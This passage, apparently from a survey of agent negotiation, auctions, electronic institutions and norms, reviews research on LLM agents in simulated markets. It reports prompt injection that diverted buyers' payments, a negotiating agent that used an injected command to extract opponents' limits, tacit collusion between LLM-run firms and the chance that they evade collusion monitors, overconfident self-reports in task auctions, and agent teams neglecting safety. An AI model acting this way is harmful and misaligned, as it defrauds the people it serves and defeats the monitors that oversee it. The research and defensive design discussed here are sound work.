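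Conventional negotiating programs still beat many LLMs. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of freight-price negotiations with invented routes and costs. Nine open LLMs, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each negotiated as both shipper and carrier. The tournament also included an optimisation program and a program that had learned by imitation. The LLMs did significantly worse than these two programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. As carriers, two of the smaller LLMs agreed a deal every time, but at prices averaging $113 and $136 below the normal rate for the route.

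Llama 3.3 70B earned the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead was not statistically significant. The tournament included no leading commercial models, so it does not show that conventional programs would beat them. Another 70-billion-parameter model almost never completed a deal because it ran too slowly on the researchers' computer.

The tournament also exposed a weakness in a conventional agent that had learned from one-to-one negotiations. As a carrier, it found a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when customers were scarce and it had to compete with other carriers. An agent that does well in one-to-one tests, like those in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, may therefore do badly in a crowded market.

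### First offers and manipulation

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market for studying many buyers and sellers at once. Each customer had an LLM agent that could search for businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and gained from a deal only if the business supplied everything the customer wanted.

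When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Ordinary keyword search gave worse results. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit further, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

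The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but one of their results was milder: GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Taking the first offer harms a customer only if a better one arrives later. The researchers suspect that the preference for first offers partly explains why long search results led to worse deals.

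FIPA's contract net has a simple defence against sellers gaining an advantage by answering quickly, because the buyer waits for the deadline and then compares all the proposals. Ordinary code could do the same for an LLM agent by holding all offers until the deadline and then presenting them together in random order. This should remove the advantage of speed, although the LLM might still favour an offer because of its place in the list. Smith's version would help less because it allowed a manager to accept the first satisfactory bid.

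The Microsoft team also tested dishonest sellers. Some businesses advertised fake awards, made up reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text to get an LLM that reads it to obey them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that, in some tests, took the first offer every time, so resisting manipulation did not mean comparing offers better.

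Prompt injection also undermines bargaining theory's assumption that a negotiator can keep its limits secret. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that won the most value for itself used an injected command to make opponents reveal their positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Opponents rated the experience of negotiating with it among the lowest 4% of all agents, which kept it from winning the overall prize.

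### Auctioning tasks among LLMs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) restates the contract net for LLM agents almost unchanged. A manager sends a task to agents listed by their Agent Cards, and they bid with an estimated time, the resources they need and their confidence that they can do it. An experiment in *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) suggests that the confidence figure is the weak point. The system, unrelated to the Agora in which agents negotiate message formats, splits a question into steps and auctions each step among LLMs. The model with the best combination of confidence and low cost wins.

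When the auction used the models' own confidence figures, it did worse than the best single model on four of five benchmarks. The models were overconfident, so the auction often favored the one with the most inflated figure. Zhou and colleagues then corrected each model's figures using its record on earlier questions, and the auction beat the best single model on all five, by 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points.

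| Benchmark | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +0.5 | +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | −0.6 | +3.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific figures) | −1.3 | +8.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | −4.0 | +2.0 |

The figures are percentage points above or below the best single model. The AIME test has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by more than three points.

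These bidders had no interests of their own, much like Smith's nodes, and one program scored all the bids. A second-price rule would not have solved the problem, because it encourages agents to report their estimates honestly but does not make those estimates correct. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent instead submits a short plan as its bid, and a jury of all the agents judges the plans. If the agents belonged to rival companies, the jury would need protection against members who vote for their own plans.

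### Do the older results apply to LLM agents?

The results about bundles do not depend on how an agent makes decisions. If haulier A saves money only by doing both jobs, that saving will not show when the jobs are announced separately, whether A's agent is an LLM or a program from 1993. Choosing among overlapping bundles is also just as hard with either kind of agent.

Results about incentives assume more about the agents. A second-price auction leads to honest bids only if each bidder knows its own cost or value and recognises that honest bidding is its best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested this with two Llama models in auctions where three agents bid for one item. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, and the experimenters told each agent what the item was worth to it. The agent that valued the item most won in all 30 trials with each model. With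 Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its exact value of 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A bid of 100 would have lost money if a rival had bid 95. An owner who replaced one model with the other could therefore change how its agent bids without seeing any difference in who won.

The older theory also assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same while it bargains. The marginal-cost formula gives the same answer regardless of which announcement arrived first or how politely the customer phrased it. In the Microsoft market, the order of offers swayed the LLM agents, and advertising swayed some of them. Stronger models released since these experiments may be less easily swayed, but an owner would have to test them to find out.

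An owner can avoid part of the problem by letting a conventional program calculate costs and set prices while the LLM reads and writes the messages. In the freight tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues gave the LLMs their exact price limits and blocked illegal offers, but most LLMs still bargained worse than the conventional programs.

This division of labour suits haulage, where a program can calculate what an extra delivery costs, but it is harder to apply to work whose quality varies. *COALESCE* (2025) argues that the contract net and standard auctions need adapting for LLM agents because their skills are hard to quantify and their results are uncertain. Similarly, for the traveller's request, a program can compare $210 with $240, but someone still has to judge how much more a quiet room is worth. In Anthropic's market, a short interview did not always reveal what a person wanted,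 and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

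## Electronic institutions: software that enforces the rules of interaction

Bidders in an auction need to know that the auctioneer counts every bid and that the winner pays, so someone has to run the auction. An electronic institution is software that plays this role for agents. It relays only the messages that its rules allow, so an agent can trade with others whose code it has never seen. Researchers call this way of preventing violations regimentation, as opposed to letting agents break rules and then punishing them.

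### The fish auction behind the idea

Fishermen on Spain's Mediterranean coast traditionally sell their catch at a downward, or Dutch, auction. *MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) describes how the auctioneer calls about four prices a second, each lower than the last, until a buyer accepts one. If the price reaches a set minimum first, the fish stays unsold.

Noriega (1997), in *Agent Mediated Auctions*, a doctoral thesis from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, took this market as the model for one in which software agents could trade. The resulting system, Fishmarket, covered registration and payment as well as bidding. Later work turned its parts into a general scheme:

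| Part | Meaning | In the fish market |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A pattern of behaviour that an agent adopts | Buyer, seller, auctioneer |
| Shared language | The message types and vocabulary that all the agents use | "Bid", "sold", names for kinds of fish |
| Scene | A conversation with fixed states, in which a permitted message or a timeout leads to the next state | Admission, auction, settlement |
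| Performative structure | A map of the scenes that shows which roles may move from one to another | A buyer reaches the auction only through admission |
| Obligation | A duty that arises in one scene and that the agent must fulfil in another | The winner of a box must pay for it |

The institution's own staff programs play some roles, such as the auctioneer. Outsiders' agents can take only external roles, such as buyer.

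### One buyer, from admission to settlement

Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues turned Fishmarket into a test-bed for tournaments between trading agents, as described in *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*. With the settings of their sample tournament, a purchase runs as follows.

1. The buyer's agent sends a login and password to the admission scene. If the market accepts the agent, it gets a credit line and can enter the auction.
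2. The auctioneer announces a box of cod and a starting price of, say, 1,800 pesetas. The price then falls by 10 pesetas every second.
3. At 1,500 pesetas, the agent bids. If no other agent bids at that price and the credit line covers it, the agent wins the box.
4. The market charges the credit line. The buyer collects the box in one settlement scene, and the seller collects the money in another.

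If two agents bid at 1,500, neither wins. The auctioneer restarts the bidding 25% higher, at 1,875, and after repeated ties picks one of the bidders at random.

Each agent communicates with the market only through a "remote control", a program that the market supplies. A buyer's agent can send it three messages: a request for admission, a bid and an exit. The bid has no content, not even a price, because by bidding the agent accepts the last price the auctioneer called. The agent therefore cannot haggle or invent a price.

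A buyer agent can, however, bid more than it can afford. If it bids 1,500 pesetas without enough credit, the market fines it 375 pesetas and expels it if it doesn't pay. Fishmarket thus combined regimentation with punishment, although it had a record of every buyer's balance and could have blocked such bids too.

### ISLANDER and AMELI

Programmers wrote the first Fishmarket's rules directly into its code. The same research group then separated the rules from the software that enforces them. In ISLANDER, a graphical editor, a designer draws the roles, scenes and links between scenes, and saves them as a file. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a program of the same name that loads any such file and runs the institution. The same program can therefore run a fish auction or a hotel booking service, though someone still has to program the staff agents for each. *Engineering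 Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004) and *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describe combining ISLANDER and AMELI with tools for analysing institutions and building agents.

ISLANDER could find some faults before launch. It checked that:

- every role, scene and message type mentioned in the rules had a definition;
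- every conversation could reach an end;
- agents in each role could get from the entrance to the exit without becoming stuck;
- agents could reach the scenes in which they had to meet their obligations.

These checks concern only the structure of the rules. They would not reveal, for example, that an auction's starting prices were too low.

At run time, AMELI gives every outside agent a program called a governor. The agent can communicate only with its governor, which handles each message the same way.

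1. The agent asks its governor to send a message in a scene.
2. The governor passes the request to the scene's manager, another AMELI program.
3. The manager checks whether the rules permit this message from this role in the scene's current state, and whether its values meet any further conditions.
4. If so, the manager updates the scene and sends the message to the receivers' governors, which deliver it. If not, the sender's governor reports the failure.

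In one test market, an agent called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros. The message had the right form and came at the right time, but it broke a condition on the quantity, so no seller received it.

Governors also keep track of obligations. In a slightly simplified form of AMELI's notation, the duty to pay for fish could read:

done(auction, sold(b, x, p)) ∧ ¬done(settlement, pay(b, p)) → obl(b, pay(p), settlement)

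If the auction scene has produced a sale of box x to buyer b at price p, and b has not yet paid p in the settlement scene, b is obliged to pay there. The governor adds this obligation to a list after the sale and removes it after the payment. The governor can block a wrong message, but it cannot make the agent send a payment. Regimentation therefore works much better for prohibitions than for duties, which is why markets also use credit lines and deposits.

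### Three cases: a government, a hotel and the fish markets

*Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) compares three institutions intended for practical use. Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online purchasing system, had the most users. The law required all federal ministries and large state companies, such as the oil company Pemex, to buy through it. The government introduced it gradually from 1996, and it had all its functions by about 2002. Compranet published each call for bids, kept the bids secret until the award, and then published the winning one. The Comptroller's Office ran the system, settled disputes and could impose penalties.

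Compranet itself used no software agents, although some suppliers used them to find suitable calls. Noriega still counts it as an electronic institution because he uses the term broadly for software that coordinates interactions, whether or not any participants are programs. Compranet shows that such software could work at national scale, but not that the software needed agents.

The second case was a framework, still in development, for running a company's information system as a set of linked institutions. A hotel, for example, would have separate institutions for reservations, check-in and guest services. The hotel would own the rules and most of the agents, so this was largely a closed deployment.

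MASFIT came closest to an open system. It let buyers send software agents to several fish markets at once while the auctions in the halls continued as before. Its backers were the regional government of Catalonia, the fish markets of three ports, and AUTEC, a firm that supplied auction equipment. The European Union funded a pilot in two of those ports, Tarragona and Vilanova.

Because the price dropped four times a second, a distant agent might have bid too late. MASFIT therefore ran a staff program for each buyer on the auction house's own computers, and the buyer's agent gave it a price limit in advance. In one recorded run, three agents set limits of 12.50, 12 and 10 euros for one lot of sardines. The first price called at or below 12.50 was 12.40, so the agent with the highest limit won at that price and got three of the four boxes it wanted.

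Cuni and colleagues wrote in 2004 that MASFIT was entering commercial use. Two years later, Noriega reported that users were still testing it and that its launch depended on a satisfactory business model for AUTEC.

### Why few institutions followed

Formalising a trade took a lot of work. MASFIT needed seven staff roles and seven scenes, besides the entrance and exit, for a trade that already had strict and almost uniform rules. A trade with looser customs would have needed more. But MASFIT's designers had finished this work by 2004, so it cannot have caused the delay that followed.

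The need for an owner with authority explains more. A message such as "bid" has an effect in the world only if a law or contract gives it one. A law backed Compranet, and the government rewrote its purchasing regulations to describe the system. MASFIT needed one contract between AUTEC and the fish markets, and others between the markets and their buyers. Each market promised to pay sellers even if a buyer defaulted, so it required a credit line or similar guarantee from every buyer. AUTEC accepted penalties if the system failed. It also ran the market's rules while supplying buyers with ready-made agents, and Noriega observed that this blurred the line between the neutral market and its customers.

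These institutions were also rigid. MASFIT accepted any buyer with sufficient guarantees and a contract, but gave the buyer's agent no choice about how to trade. Fixed rules like these work for selling boxes of sardines, but under them a traveller who wanted to swap breakfast for a late checkout could not propose it unless the designer had foreseen the request. Compranet left more room for interpretation, but it needed officials to settle disagreements. Noriega acknowledged that his approach assumed repeated dealings under fairly stable procedures.

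Finally, conventional software could enforce many of the same rules. An online shop doesn't let customers pay before they have chosen something, and its forms reject an order for 0 units. AMELI's general machinery had an advantage mainly where many strangers' agents had to move through several linked conversations, and few businesses had such visitors. These reasons are hard to rank from only three cases, one of them unfinished, but Compranet's success suggests that a powerful owner mattered more than sophisticated agents.

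### Gateways, orchestrators and marketplaces

Developers now put similar intermediaries between LLM agents, usually without calling them institutions. A gateway checks which tools an agent may call and how often, much as a governor checked messages. An orchestrator decides which agent works next, as AMELI's managers controlled movement through scenes. A marketplace admits sellers, sets the format of offers and handles payment, so it resembles a whole institution with an owner.

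A2A's task states form a very small scene, since a task that has ended accepts no more messages. A2A can group related tasks under one context identifier, and a message can refer to earlier tasks. But it has no rules about which task must follow which, and it does not record that a completed booking creates a duty to pay. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, agrees with other recent analyses that there is no governance layer above MCP and A2A.

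An intermediary that examines each call separately cannot enforce rules about order. It has no record of earlier calls, so it might permit a second refund to the same customer because the agent has the right to issue refunds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that the monitor observe every step, including those it would never block. In AMELI, likewise, all messages passed through governors, and each scene's manager tracked the scene's state.

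Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, built something close to ISLANDER and AMELI for LLM agents. An LLM reads a task description and writes a coordination protocol. A model checker then explores every possible order of events, within set limits, to find faults such as two agents waiting for each other forever. If it finds one, the LLM uses the failing sequence of events to repair the protocol. All 48 test tasks eventually passed, 62.5% of them at the first attempt. During execution, a monitor rejects any message whose channel or label is not in the protocol.

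With the same monitor in place, 14.1% of runs got stuck under checked protocols, compared with 31.1% under unchecked ones. The monitor leaves the order of steps to the agents' prompts instead of enforcing it. In a separate comparison, 8.8% of monitored runs ended in deadlock because agents took steps out of order. AMELI's scene managers would have rejected those steps.

Blocking wrong actions can also help agents finish their work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where a forbidden action would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible, so blocking it raised the success rate. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its checks. A check can help only if agents would otherwise make the mistake and can find another way to complete the task once blocked.

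### Governance graphs in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested whether institutional rules could prevent collusion between two firms, each run by an LLM. Both firms made the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. Earlier research had found that LLMs in this position tend to divide the market without communicating, with each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

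The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each:

- **No rules**: the firms simply pursued profit.
- **Prompt only**: the prompt also included a fixed text that forbade collusion.
- **Governance graph**: a public file listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined, suspended or rehabilitating) and the permitted moves between them. A conventional program looked for signs of collusion in the published quantities, and another moved firms between states. Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit.

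| | No rules | Prompt only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 = none, 4 = severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Market concentration above the competitive benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The benchmark is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt had no reliable effect. When GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the average collusion level rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement was frequent, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

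A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), traces the approach back to ISLANDER and AMELI. But the graph relied on penalties and let firms choose any quantities except during a suspension, whereas a governor would have blocked a forbidden choice.

The experiment leaves two doubts about how much the penalties achieved. Firms under the graph received a new notice each round about their status and how to recover, while the prompt-only firms saw the same text throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from feedback. The program also penalised concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities that the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms could have learned to avoid those signs while coordinating in some other way, and the researchers warn that fixed thresholds invite such gaming. The fall in profit does not rule this out, because it may partly reflect the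 fines.

### Changing the agents while the rules stay the same

An electronic institution is supposed to give the same guarantees regardless of who built the agents. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) explicitly separates the institution, which it describes as a structured record of rights, positions and rules, from the abilities and aims of the agents inside it.

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested the idea in a simulated mining settlement. Five inhabitants had duties such as drawing water and digging ore. A central ledger checked every attempted action against the state of the simulated world, then accepted it or refused it with a reason. The researchers damaged the programs that controlled the inhabitants, restarted them mid-task, and finally replaced them with an LLM, DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

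The agents' efficiency changed greatly, but the ledger never accepted a false report of completed work or counted the same work twice. The LLM was a weak test of whether the ledger would reject false reports, because all 2,581 of its completion claims were true. The researchers ran a harder test by giving the original programs false information. The programs that trusted it made 5,455 impossible attempts, and the ledger refused them all. Each affected run still wasted about 900 actions, so the rules protected the records but did not stop agents from acting on false information.

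The ledger could be this strict because it had complete information about a simulated world, but a booking institution doesn't have complete information about a hotel's rooms. Also, none of the agents looked for a way around the rules, as a dishonest trader's agent might.

### What a filter can guarantee when the content is free text

Fishmarket's remote control could check a bid completely because the bid had no content, but an LLM agent's message may contain several paragraphs. Suppose a hotel's agent sends an offer with fields for the price and dates, plus a free-text description. A governor can guarantee that the agent has the right to make offers, that the offer arrives before the deadline, and that the price is a number no higher than $250, but not that the room is quiet. Unless it can interpret the description, it will miss a sentence that adds a $40 cleaning fee.

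Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compared checking a message's form with checking its substance. LLM agents reported clues to a logic puzzle, and another LLM used the accepted reports to find the answer. One report had the correct format but misstated its clue. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher with a filter that compared reports with the original clues than with one that checked only the format. Checking substance this way requires access to the original evidence, which the hotel may not provide.

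Han found that in some other tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from institutional rules, because it could do the same work from the raw information. Better models may therefore make some checks unnecessary, but a traveller's agent with a better model still cannot see the hotel's rooms.

*Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs. When an action needs a reviewer's approval, the monitor verifies that the approval exists and marks it as used. Even with these proofs, the system still depends on the reviewer's judgement.

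A governor could use an LLM to read the text. The LLM might catch the cleaning fee, but it would sometimes be wrong and would be open to prompt injection.

Making only the structured fields binding is more dependable. The marketplace's contract could state that the hotel may charge only the amount in the price field, even if the description mentions other charges. The agents could still discuss breakfast or a quiet room in ordinary language, but any term they wanted to be binding would need its own field. This resembles MASFIT, where contracts determined what a bid committed the buyer to.

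Free text can still influence an LLM before it takes a binding step. In Microsoft's simulated market, prompt injection diverted customers' payments to dishonest sellers. A filter that checked only the form of each payment would have let these payments through, because the customers' own agents had sent them and the amounts and recipients were valid.

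## Norms: rules that agents can break

An electronic institution can block a forbidden message, but it cannot make a haulier's lorry arrive on time. Researchers handled duties like this with norms, which state both what an agent must do and what happens if it doesn't. The agent can still break a norm, so the designer has to give it a reason to comply.

### From traffic laws to choices

In early work, agents could not choose to break the rules. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) discusses a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every interaction, but if everyone programmed freely, the robots might have to negotiate at every step. The paper proposes a compromise called a social law, which every programmer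 builds in beforehand. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

The paper proves what such laws can do on an n-by-n grid. Under the simplest law, all robots move constantly along one winding route through every point. They never collide, even if they cannot sense one another, but a robot may need about n² steps to reach a point next to it. A second law, for robots that can detect others one step away, adds a coarser grid of one-way streets and gives priority at junctions to the first arrival, so robots can plan routes close to the shortest.

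These guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged this in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, and noted that separate designers might find some laws irrational to follow. He called a social law stable if neither of two agents has a reason to break it while the other keeps it, assuming each judges its actions by their worst possible outcome. He also proved that some encounters have no stable law. In those cases, a designer can block the tempting action or penalize it.

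Blocking violations also has drawbacks. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues object in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* that constraints on behaviour severely limit agents' autonomy. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum add in *Norms in Multiagent Systems* that violations can sometimes benefit the whole system. For example, a haulier that delivers furniture late because it stopped to carry urgent medicine has broken a rule, but few people would want software to prevent that.

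### A norm for late delivery

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also proposed a format for norms that programs can read. In that format, a haulier's duty to deliver on time could be:

```
OBLIGED((haulier DO deliver(goods, customer))
  BEFORE (friday-noon)
  IF (done(accept(haulier, order))))
```

This line covers only the duty itself. A full norm also states how to detect a violation and what to do about it.

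| Part | In the late-delivery norm |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The haulier |
| Condition | The haulier has accepted the order |
| Obligation or prohibition | Obligation to deliver the goods to the customer |
| Deadline | Noon on Friday |
| Detection | A clock alerts the monitor at noon, and the monitor looks for a signed receipt |
| Sanction | The haulier pays the customer $100 |
| Repair | The haulier delivers by noon on Saturday, or pays for another haulier to do so |

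The repair is separate from the sanction because a fine does not deliver the missing goods. In an example from Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, an agent starts to assign a donated organ to a patient without checking compatibility. The sanction is a report to the board, while the repair is to stop the assignment, record the incident, wait for the check and then resume.

### When breaking a rule pays

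Suppose the haulier's agent cares only about money. Let g be its gain from delivering late, p the probability that someone detects the violation, and s the sanction. The agent complies if

g < p × s

Suppose the haulier can earn an extra $40 by doing another job first, and the fine for late delivery is $100. If customers report half of all late deliveries, the expected fine is $50, so the agent delivers on time. If they report only 30%, the expected fine is $30, so the agent delivers late. The designer could prevent this by raising the fine above $133 or improving detection.

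Mistaken fines weaken the incentive. If the monitor also fines a punctual haulier with probability q, the condition becomes g < (p − q) × s. With p at 50% and q at 20%, the $100 fine deters lateness only when the haulier gains less than $30 from it.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, can pay the fine and has no other concerns, such as its reputation. As with levelled commitment, the agent can still gain by breaking the norm, for example by delivering late and paying the $100 fine to take a $300 emergency job.

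### Conflicting rules and vague rules

Norms can conflict even when each is sensible on its own. If a second norm forbids drivers to work more than nine hours a day, a haulier whose lorry is stuck in traffic may be unable to obey both.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues found a conflict in Dutch rules on police registers of serious crime. One clause requires the system to log every automated retrieval of data unless a ministerial decree exempts it. Another exempts retrievals that result from linking data, if there is a report of the link. A program that applied both clauses literally would conclude both that it must log such a retrieval and that it need not.

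Resolving conflicts between clauses while the system runs is slow, so the recommended approach is to resolve them beforehand. A programmer can merge the conflicting clauses into one rule, but that makes it hard to see what to change when the law changes. Alternatively, the programmer can store the clauses separately, mark one as an exception to the other, and have a program merge them after each change. This method was still in development.

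Other rules are too vague to check directly. For example, a police officer should not have more private information than an investigation needs, but a program cannot easily tell how much is needed. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues sort checks by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy at any time | Only users with full access may appoint other users | Check every time |
| Easy with an extra record | A buyer must bid at least once before leaving an auction | Keep a note for each buyer |
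| Too slow to do constantly | Searching all of a large market's past trades | Check at night, when the system is idle, or at random |
| Needs outside knowledge | An administrator must correct false data | Ask a person |
| Not directly observable | Auctioneers send one another secret messages | Look for an indirect sign |

Indirect signs can mislead. "Handle the vaccines carefully" might become "keep the temperature below 8°C", which a haulier could obey while dropping the box.

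*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) observes that LLM agents rarely receive norms in formal logic. Their norms come from training and from prompts such as "always respect user privacy". An LLM can apply such a prompt to cases that no programmer foresaw, but outsiders cannot know exactly how it interprets "privacy". A monitor that imposes fines still needs a mutually accepted test for violations.

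### Ostrom's principles and the cost of monitoring

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared limited resources without privatising them or handing them to a central authority. In 1990 she published eight principles found in the arrangements that lasted. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of them into formal rules for software agents:

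1. It is clear who may use the resource.
2. The rules for taking it suit local conditions.
3. The users help to choose those rules.
4. The monitors are users or answer to them.
5. Sanctions grow with repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

A simulation tested the rules with 100 members and 20 outsiders, who drew on a shared pool of up to 10,000 units. The pool's refill rate changed every 50 steps. Half of the members could take up to 20% more than their share, and 5% made honest mistakes. Each set of rules had 100 runs of up to 500 steps.

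With only the first three principles, four-fifths of the pools ran dry before step 140. Adding monitoring and expelling agents for a first reported offence saved most pools, but far more than 50 agents lost their membership, partly because of honest mistakes. The fifth principle replaced immediate expulsion with suspensions of 5, 10 and 15 steps, and no pools ran dry. Allowing appeals kept even more members, although a few pools ran dry early because deliberate offences were sometimes misjudged as mistakes.

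Monitoring used 50 units from the pool for each member checked, so checking 10% of the members used about 500 units per step. The table shows how much the agents obtained in total, in thousands of units, when the institution expelled members for a first reported offence. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| Members checked per step | All members obey | Half may take too much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,987 | 606 |
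| 1% | 1,829 | 734 |
| 10% | 405 | 1,306 |

When all the members were honest, checking 10% of them emptied every pool before step 150. The best checking rate depends on how many members cheat, which the designer of an open system cannot know in advance.

The compliance formula shows what agents would have done if they had weighed gains against expected losses. A member asked for 50 units on average, in nine steps out of ten, so it could gain about 10 units by taking too much and would lose about 225 in a five-step suspension. With 10% of members checked, the expected loss is 22.5 units, which outweighs the gain. With 1% checked, it is only 2.25 units, so a first offence is worthwhile. Permanent expulsion should deter cheating even at 1%, because a member can lose hundreds of steps of supply. Yet every pool under that regime ran dry when half of the members could cheat. Severe penalties do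 little to deter agents like these simulated members, which did not look ahead and changed their behaviour only in response to sanctions.

Pitt and colleagues conclude that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions. Their results support a narrower claim, since honest members did almost as well as possible with only three of them. The simulation also had a monitor that never made mistakes and offenders that could reform after punishment.

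### Conventions that nobody designed

Some rules need no designer or fines because everyone benefits from following the same one, as drivers do when they all use the same side of the road, whichever it is. Researchers use the naming game, which grew out of work by Luc Steels in the 1990s, to simulate how such conventions arise. In a simple version, two agents meet at random and one proposes a name for an object. If the other already knows the name, both forget all the alternatives. If not, it adds the name to its memory. After many such meetings, the whole population uses one name, although no agent ever sees the whole population. When several names are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one adopted.

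Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with 24 LLM agents. In each encounter, two agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention a larger group. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on one letter by about round 15, while Llama 2 populations took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

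Unlike the simulated agents, the LLMs favoured particular letters as a group, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When only Q and M were available, a single Llama 3.1 agent initially chose each about half the time. After two mismatches, an agent that had started with M returned to it 85% of the time, but one that had started with Q returned to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences pushed whole populations towards M, and testing one agent's first choice would not have revealed these differences.

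Agents that always used the other letter could overturn a settled convention if they made up a large enough share of the group. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. At the low end, someone who owned a few agents could change the convention for everyone.

A critique argued that these results could equally come from data leakage, meaning that the models had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. Memorised text could more easily explain why the agents converged than why they treated Q and M differently. In any case, no agent in the game profits by departing from the convention, whereas a haulier may profit by delivering late.

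### Naming who is responsible

A norm can also fail because nobody treats it as their job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

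The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Using a more capable model therefore did not reliably make a team safer.

The transcripts pointed to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, so the teams less often tested the whole program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

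The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Averaged across models, the sepsis programs improved on those of an ordinary team by:

| Change | Extra cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Manager writes a safety document | 15 |
| One programmer becomes safety lead | 26 |
| Both | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Making one safety lead solely responsible, with explicit authority to change any file, had effects that varied between models. Only the combination of the lead and the document worked reliably. All the agents were Claude models with a shared purpose, so the study does not show whether a lead could control agents with rival owners.

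### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to an open system by giving each user a separate agent. The agents shared a budget for AI jobs, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study compared this setup with a single agent that served everyone.

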